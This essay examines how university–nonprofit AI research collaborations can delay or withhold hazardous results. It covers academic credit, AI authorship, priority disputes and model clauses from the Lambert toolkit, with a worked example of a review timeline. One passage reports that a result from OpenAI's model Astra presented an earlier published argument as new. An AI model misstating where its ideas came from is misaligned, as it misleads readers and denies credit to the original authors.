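An academic can lose a job over a publication delay that would hardly affect a nonprofit's employee. Suppose an assistant professor proves an important theorem 42 months after being hired, and the university asks outside experts for letters at 60 months. With a 90-day delay, the experts have had 15 months to read the paper. With a 24-month delay, the paper appears six months after the university asks for letters. Doctoral students have even less time, and those at universities such as Stanford can't submit a secret thesis.

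The people who decide on an employee's future at a nonprofit have usually seen the employee's work, so they have less need of a publication record to judge it. MIRI told applicants in 2018 that they needed neither a doctorate nor previous research experience, so it was not relying on publication records to hire people either. Having few publications becomes a disadvantage when the employee leaves, particularly for a university post.

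MIRI credited some people publicly without releasing their ideas, so outsiders could not judge the ideas. Soares named Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and himself as the sources of MIRI's new research directions, and said Fallenstein's earlier work had begun about three years before. He also reported solving the original version of a problem about how an AI system can trust the successors it builds, with a paper to follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually". A hiring committee could give little weight to a theorem that had been announced but not published.

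### Ways to get credit later

A researcher can prove that a private result existed by a certain date. They run the manuscript through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and post the string publicly. When they release the manuscript, anyone can run the same function and check that the strings match. They should add random text to the file before hashing it, or someone could guess a short result and test the guess against the string.

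Robert Hooke did much the same in 1676, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and explained it two years later. Such a record doesn't show who wrote the file or whether the result is correct. A researcher could also post strings for several rival guesses and reveal only the right one.

Researchers can receive credit very late even when they leave a good record of their work. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent a sealed envelope to the Academy of Sciences in Paris. He died that June. When the academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that Doeblin had already worked out part of the mathematics of random motion that had since been named after Kiyosi Itô.

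Researchers who delay publication can also lose credit. Clifford Cocks devised what became RSA encryption at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Cocks had a successful career inside the agency, but the method is named after the three academics who published it.

Recommendation letters can help a researcher get credit while a result is still withheld. A colleague with access to the work can describe the researcher's ability, and roughly how important the result is, without revealing it. But a hiring or promotion committee can't check these claims, and the people with access are often close collaborators, whose praise counts for less.

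Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that mathematics departments rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work when they hire. They propose this in response to AI, but it would also help someone whose best result is unpublished, because a committee can test a candidate's understanding of a subject that is safe to discuss.

AI has made it riskier to delay publishing results. In November 2026 Anthropic proved a conjecture from 1979 about which algebraic problems are hard to compute, and OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. If a team had privately proved the conjecture in October and agreed to a 90-day delay, it would have lost priority to both companies.

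### Can an AI system be an author?

In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI. Abrishami found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the figure had reached 25% by August, with 6% crediting AI with a substantial contribution to the research. By late November, about half disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

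Most publishers do not accept AI systems as authors. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), these publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rejects AI authorship because a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. An AI system would fail the ICMJE's fourth condition for the same reason.

In June, mathematicians took a similar position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which reserves credit and responsibility for humans. It asks authors to disclose their tools in a separate section, actively look for the sources of ideas an AI system supplied, and say when they could not find them. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

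Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes be its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the declaration's position as a political statement, not a logical consequence of what "author" means. The refusers have a point, since a byline that names only the person who typed a prompt misleads readers about who found the proof. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, thinks mathematicians would do better to develop new forms of recognition and new tenure standards than to preserve the old culture.

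AI companies have not settled on one way to credit authors. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question about distances between points. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the whole company had achieved the result, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof. Computational Complexity agreed in that case but expected difficulties with later papers.

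Quanta Magazine reported in November that Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* (Linford, 2026) describes the proof of the 1979 conjecture as credited to a Claude model. But a few days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on a personal website, as a person working with Claude (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). In February, four physicists had added an OpenAI employee to their paper as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to *What does generative AI mean for science?* (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett).

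The case for human responsibility is strongest for citations. A computer can check a proof, but not whether the ideas in it came from somebody else. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by its model Astra. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University complained that one of them, on packing balls in many dimensions, relied on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as new (Howlett, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). Another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier work in the paper, but he faulted the company's publicity for ignoring it. OpenAI later corrected its announcement.

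### The Copenhagen complaint

Failing to cite a published paper is fairly easy to demonstrate, but a dispute over unpublished work is much harder to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. Hunt (2026) examined the claim for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 copies of Claude had searched for 21 hours and narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20. Nobody yet knows what the system they found does.

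Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's reported discovery of a viral DNA pattern was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work. He had kept dissertation drafts and analyses on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He says he described the system in 2022 (Martínez Ron, 2026, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*).

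Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and accepts that he can't prove it did. He thinks it more likely that people with prior knowledge guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six people credited on Anthropic's preprint are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic told the New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

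The agents could also have found the pattern independently, since they were searching a large DNA database for such patterns. Outsiders can't yet compare Mestre's work with Anthropic's. A public hash from 2022 would have let Mestre prove the date of his description, but not whether Anthropic benefited from it.

### What a joint project now has to decide

A university and a nonprofit working together need a shared rule on which AI services may see unpublished results. If the nonprofit is withholding a finding because it might speed up AI development, even one student who pastes the draft into a chatbot gives a copy to an AI company, whatever that company promises to do with it. A model run on the team's own machines avoids this, though it may be less capable.

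The team also has to decide whom to list as authors. An organisational byline like OpenAI's would leave a doctoral student without a publication in their own name to show employers, and most journals would reject a paper that listed Claude as an author. Listing only humans and disclosing in detail how AI was used is therefore the safest choice for now, even for a nonprofit that would credit a model on its own blog.

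Proposals differ on what to disclose about AI use. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and gives an example that names the model used and each task it performed, such as finding sources and helping with the bibliography. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would normally describe what the tools did without advertising a product. Naming the model seems better for alignment research, where a particular model's behaviour may affect the result. Someone on the team should also be responsible for checking whether ideas the model supplied have an earlier source.

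AI may also change how much credit people deserve. Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, but would credit contributions such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. In the two cases above, this would favour the funder's adviser over the engineer, since AI can now write much of the code for an experiment. The engineer could reply that deciding what to measure was the indispensable part. Guo proposed this for judging the merit of mathematical work, and a team that used it to choose authors would risk leaving out the person who best understands how the experiment ran.

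## What can a collaboration agreement settle in advance?

An agreement can settle who owns the results, how long a partner may review a paper and who makes the final decision on whether to release it. The partners can't settle in advance whether a particular result is dangerous, because the result doesn't exist yet.

No published contract between a university and an alignment nonprofit seems to deal with hazardous results. The closest British model is the Lambert toolkit, which universities, companies and professional bodies developed together. The toolkit dates from 2005 and aims for a compromise that favours neither universities nor industry, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *The Lambert toolkit 8 years on*. *Model agreements for collaborative research*, a British government page, says the toolkit is due for an update to reflect Brexit.

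*Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018) is probably the best fit of the toolkit's 11 agreements, because it divides the results between the university and its partner and lets academics publish. Its drafters had business partners in mind, so a joint alignment project would need to change it. The wording below is one possible starting point that a lawyer would have to adapt to local law.

| Clause | Suggested wording |
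|---|---|
| Background IP | Each party keeps what it brings. A schedule lists it, and the other party may use it only for the project. |
| Code | Each party will license its project code under an open licence when the team releases the code. |
| Review | The nonprofit may comment on a draft within 30 days. It may ask for more time, but no delay may last beyond 90 days from the day it received the draft. |
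| Release | The researchers decide what to release. Outside advisers may recommend changes, a delay or no release. |
| Separate work | The nonprofit will do the hazardous work listed in a schedule with its own staff and money, and without students. |
| Managed access | The team may limit listed data or code to vetted users, and will reconsider each limit every year. |
| Deadlock | The project leads have 14 days to resolve a dispute, and senior officers then have another 14. If both fail, the researchers may publish once the 90 days end. |
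| Leaving | Either party may leave on three months' notice. Every researcher keeps the right to publish results they helped produce. |

### Background IP and code

Under *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A*, each party keeps its background IP and gives the other a free licence to use it only for the project. The government's guidance to the toolkit, *University and business collaboration agreements*, advises listing any background that the project depends on, because a party otherwise has no obligation to supply it. A professor who needs a nonprofit's 500 private prompts should therefore check that the agreement lists them.

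The parties must also decide whether all background is confidential or only what its owner marks as confidential. A university has good reason to insist on marking. The contract checklist in Stanford University's *Export Controls* guidance covers whether a partner's proprietary information is clearly defined, whether the university can protect it, and whether researchers can remove it from their results before publishing. The 500 prompts would probably pass all three tests. A private theory of how models learn might fail the last one, because a paper that builds on the theory can't leave it out.

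A nonprofit may not want to describe a secret idea even in a list, and a policy like Stanford's rules out a confidential annex. The list could instead identify a manuscript by its date and hash. The nonprofit could then prove later what it had brought, but the university would still have to learn enough about the idea to judge whether it was central to the research.

The open licence should take effect when the team releases the code. If it took effect as soon as somebody wrote it, anyone who obtained a copy of a dangerous program would already have permission to share it. The team should also delete an optional clause in the Lambert agreement that lets the partner negotiate for an exclusive licence. While that option lasts, the university can't license its results to anyone else, so it can't release its code openly.

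The guidance recommends avoiding joint ownership where possible. It is simpler to give each part of the program one owner and have every owner promise an open licence at the start.

The funder may have its own rules about releasing results. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, gives the example of a team whose funding requires it to publish everything, but which realises halfway through the project that publishing some of the work would be risky. Teams should ask for an exception before they sign the grant agreement.

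### Review without a veto

*Model Collaboration Agreement 4A*, if signed unchanged, would give a nonprofit too little control over some results and too much over others. The university must tell the nonprofit about any planned publication that contains the nonprofit's results or background, and the nonprofit then has 15 or 30 days to object. It can delay the paper only to seek a patent or similar protection, not because publication would be dangerous. But if the nonprofit owns a confidential result that it can't or won't patent, it can permanently stop the university from publishing that result.

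The parties decide which results the partner will own, so a nonprofit could ask to own every result that makes AI more capable. The agreement's definition of intellectual property includes rights over confidential information, so this might even cover an unpublished theorem. The nonprofit could then use its ownership to block publication, and a university with a policy like Stanford's would have to refuse the clause.

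Under the suggested wording, the nonprofit can ask for a short delay because of a hazard but has no permanent control over project results. A 30-day review is within the ordinary limits at Stanford, Harvard, Oregon and Arizona State, but some of them would need to specially approve a review or a 90-day delay on safety grounds.

UIDP notes that a company usually needs to delay publication only to file a patent application. A nonprofit worried about a hazard has to use the delay to warn someone, suggest a safer version of the paper or persuade the authors to wait.

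The nonprofit should also promise not to order its staff to withhold their approval as co-authors, since that would let it block the paper after all.

### Who decides, and who advises?

Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards with at least one member from each of their technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would skim each paper, exempt any that were clearly harmless and write a recommendation on the rest, perhaps within two weeks. It could recommend publishing all of a paper, part of it or none. Each company would choose whether its board's decisions were binding.

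In a joint project, the advisers' role could be limited to making recommendations, since binding decisions would give outsiders a veto over publication. The university and the nonprofit could each choose one adviser and agree on a third. The researchers would have to respond to the advice in writing before publishing. A nonprofit that withholds results by default may still find this too weak, because a professor could respond and publish anyway.

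Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) advises journals and conferences to keep decisions about danger separate from ordinary peer review, because the two require different expertise. It also warns against judging a paper only by the risks its authors list, since authors might then hide the worst ones. Wasil and colleagues propose a questionnaire on catastrophic risks for researchers to fill in before they publish. The advisers in a joint project could use such a questionnaire, but they should also read the draft.

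If the researchers withhold something, they should record why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that alignment researchers release their materials by default, with documented exceptions for information hazards. To score full marks for transparency, a paper that withholds materials must list them, justify each exception, describe the safeguards and how others can get access, and state when the authors will reconsider.

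*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) also favours sharing knowledge. But it advises that a team should generally not publish the full technical details of a system it believes is conscious, because others might copy the system and mistreat it.

Both proposals are hard to apply to a theorem, because even listing it as withheld could reveal which question it answers.

Partnership on AI suggests that a team withholding work could set a fixed release date, wait for a particular event or reconsider at regular intervals. Wasil and colleagues combine the first two, proposing that researchers put the paper in a private, timestamped store and publish it when another team publishes something similar, or after a set time. Somebody must then judge whether the other paper is similar enough, and the two teams will probably have to share the credit. A university could accept this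 arrangement as the researchers' own choice, but not as a condition of the grant.

### Separate projects and restricted material

Some work is clearly hazardous from the start, such as building a tool that strips safeguards from models. The nonprofit can do this work with its own staff and machines while the university studies defences. This division protects the student's right to publish and gives the nonprofit full control over release, provided its funders allow that.

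Partnership on AI recommends considering risks early, while researchers can still change their plans, as do Wasil and colleagues. The joint team could therefore review its research questions before starting and move any that it expects to produce hazards.

Managed access suits datasets and code. Partnership on AI suggests terms that forbid users to share material without permission or use it beyond the stated purpose, but recognises that vetting users and enforcing the terms are difficult. An outside organisation could hold the material, as IBBIS does for the protein study.

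If a British university holds the material, someone could request it under freedom of information law. *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* requires the university to consult its partner, here the nonprofit, before disclosing the partner's confidential information. An optional addition requires the university to refuse disclosure if the partner asks it to and covers the cost of any resulting claims. The university would still have to disclose the information if a court or the Information Commissioner ordered it to.

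### What happens to a dangerous result in month 8?

Suppose a professor and a doctoral student at a British university start a 12-month project with a nonprofit's engineer on 1 January 2027. The university has the same 90-day limit as Stanford, and everyone signs the suggested agreement. DSIT pays for the work under the Alignment Project's sample terms. Those terms let the government support other projects with any material the team produces. The student must submit a thesis by 14 January 2028.

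On 16 August the three prove a theorem about which training examples shape a model's goals. The nonprofit notices that a company could use the theorem to train more capable models with much less data.

| Date in 2027 | Day of review | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 0 | The team sends its draft to the nonprofit |
| 10 September | 9 | The team's monthly report to DSIT is due |
| 1 October | 30 | The nonprofit objects, on the last day it can, and consults the advisers |
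| 15 October | 44 | The advisers make their recommendation |
| 29 October | 58 | The project leads run out of time to agree |
| 12 November | 72 | The senior officers run out of time to agree |
| 30 November | 90 | The researchers may publish |

The team has to report to DSIT before the nonprofit finishes reading the draft. If the report includes the proof, the government will hold a copy that it can publish to support other projects. The collaboration agreement can't prevent this, because the Lambert wording leaves each party's obligations to its funder unchanged. Even if the team leaves out the details, DSIT may ask for them, so the nonprofit can't be sure the result will stay private until day 90.

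In the easiest outcome, the advisers suggest publishing the theorem without a section on how to save data, and everyone agrees. The paper comes out in October and the student includes the theorem in the thesis. The nonprofit gains a little time at most, because a skilled reader may work out the missing section.

If the professor and student reject the nonprofit's objection, they may publish on 30 November, 45 days before the thesis is due. The nonprofit can leave with three months' notice, but the others keep their right to publish. If the engineer personally refuses to approve the paper, the professor and student can write their own account of the proof and credit the engineer's contribution in the text.

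The nonprofit might instead persuade the professor but not the student. The student can still publish alone, and has a strong reason to because their thesis is due in January. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most willing to publish decides for everyone. If the university protects students' right to publish, it can't let the professor overrule the student.

If all three agree to withhold the theorem, the student needs other material for the thesis or a way to submit the thesis confidentially. *University and business collaboration agreements* includes a sample clause that lets a partner require outside examiners and library readers to sign confidentiality undertakings. A university that accepted a confidential thesis could award the degree on time, but when the student looked for a job, few employers could read this important result.

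Another team might also publish the theorem in December. The three could then release their own timestamped version, but they would probably lose much of the credit.

The thesis deadline could easily have come earlier. If it had been 15 October, the student would have had to submit 46 days before the review period ended. The agreement should therefore let a student submit on time even if a review is still under way.

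### Where does drafting fail?

The parties can't describe a hazard precisely before anyone finds it. A definition that covers anything that might speed up AI development could include most good theories of how models learn. A list of known dangers would have missed the theorem in the example, since the team was studying how models acquire goals. Partnership on AI notes that AI researchers don't agree on what counts as risky research.

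The best response is to use a broad definition with mild consequences. If a paper that meets the definition only goes through a two-week reading by advisers, wrongly including a harmless paper does little damage. The same definition would do much more harm in a clause that let the nonprofit block publication.

Moving hazardous work to a separate project can fail too. By August, the professor and student already know the theorem, so moving the work would not hide it from them. If the nonprofit had moved the research in March because it suspected a hazard, the academics might have lost the central idea of their project. Under a policy like Stanford's, the partners couldn't fix this by letting only the professor see the nonprofit's work.

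A contract also can't make a co-author forget what they learned in the project. *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* forbids each party to use the other's confidential information outside the project, except for anything that party develops independently. A professor who helped prove a theorem could hardly show that they had a later, similar idea independently. A ban on using the theorem might therefore stop the professor from working in part of their own field for years.

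Suing after a leak would do little to repair the harm. The Lambert agreement sets no limit on liability for deliberate breaches, but the nonprofit would probably recover only its own losses. If a leaked theorem makes AI more dangerous, most of the harm falls on people who never signed the contract.

Keeping the group small helps more. By day 72 of the example, three authors, three advisers and two senior officers know the theorem. If each has a 99.5% chance of keeping it secret, a figure Wasil and colleagues use, the chance of a leak is about 4%.

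### Do fast review and trust do most of the work?

Someone who has run a joint project might reply that these clauses rarely matter. Researchers who trust each other discuss a worrying result the day they find it, and a quick review settles most cases without anyone consulting the contract. On this view, the team should choose its partners carefully and keep the agreement short.

Some evidence supports this. WMDP and *Deep Ignorance* voluntarily withheld sensitive material, and Microsoft's partners kept the protein problem confidential for ten months. But these projects succeeded and were published, and outsiders are less likely to hear of a project that collapsed in an argument. Also, none of these projects had to withhold its main finding to avoid speeding up AI.

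The evidence for quick reviews is mostly indirect. Wasil and colleagues cite DeepMind's review committee, which met every two weeks, so frequent review is at least feasible. They also cite research in which checklists helped medical staff notice risks and reduced deaths from complications. But an adviser reading a new theorem has to guess what other people will do with it, which is harder to put on a checklist than the clear steps a surgical team follows.

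Navaie reports that a test of the proposed scoring system on eight alignment papers produced an agreement score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were therefore fairly consistent, but the test did not examine whether the system leads to better decisions about dangerous results.

Trust also depends on particular people, who may leave during a project. The Lambert agreement includes a standard clause that makes the written contract the whole agreement, so a new director could lawfully ignore an informal promise that a predecessor made before the contract was signed. Promises that matter, such as letting the student submit the thesis on time, should be in the contract.

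A team can test with little effort whether its members would agree on publishing a result. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2019 dinner, hosted by Partnership on AI, at which AI researchers and others acted as a review panel and debated whether to publish an imaginary paper. A joint project could do the same in its first month by applying its real agreement to an invented theorem, while both sides can still change the wording.
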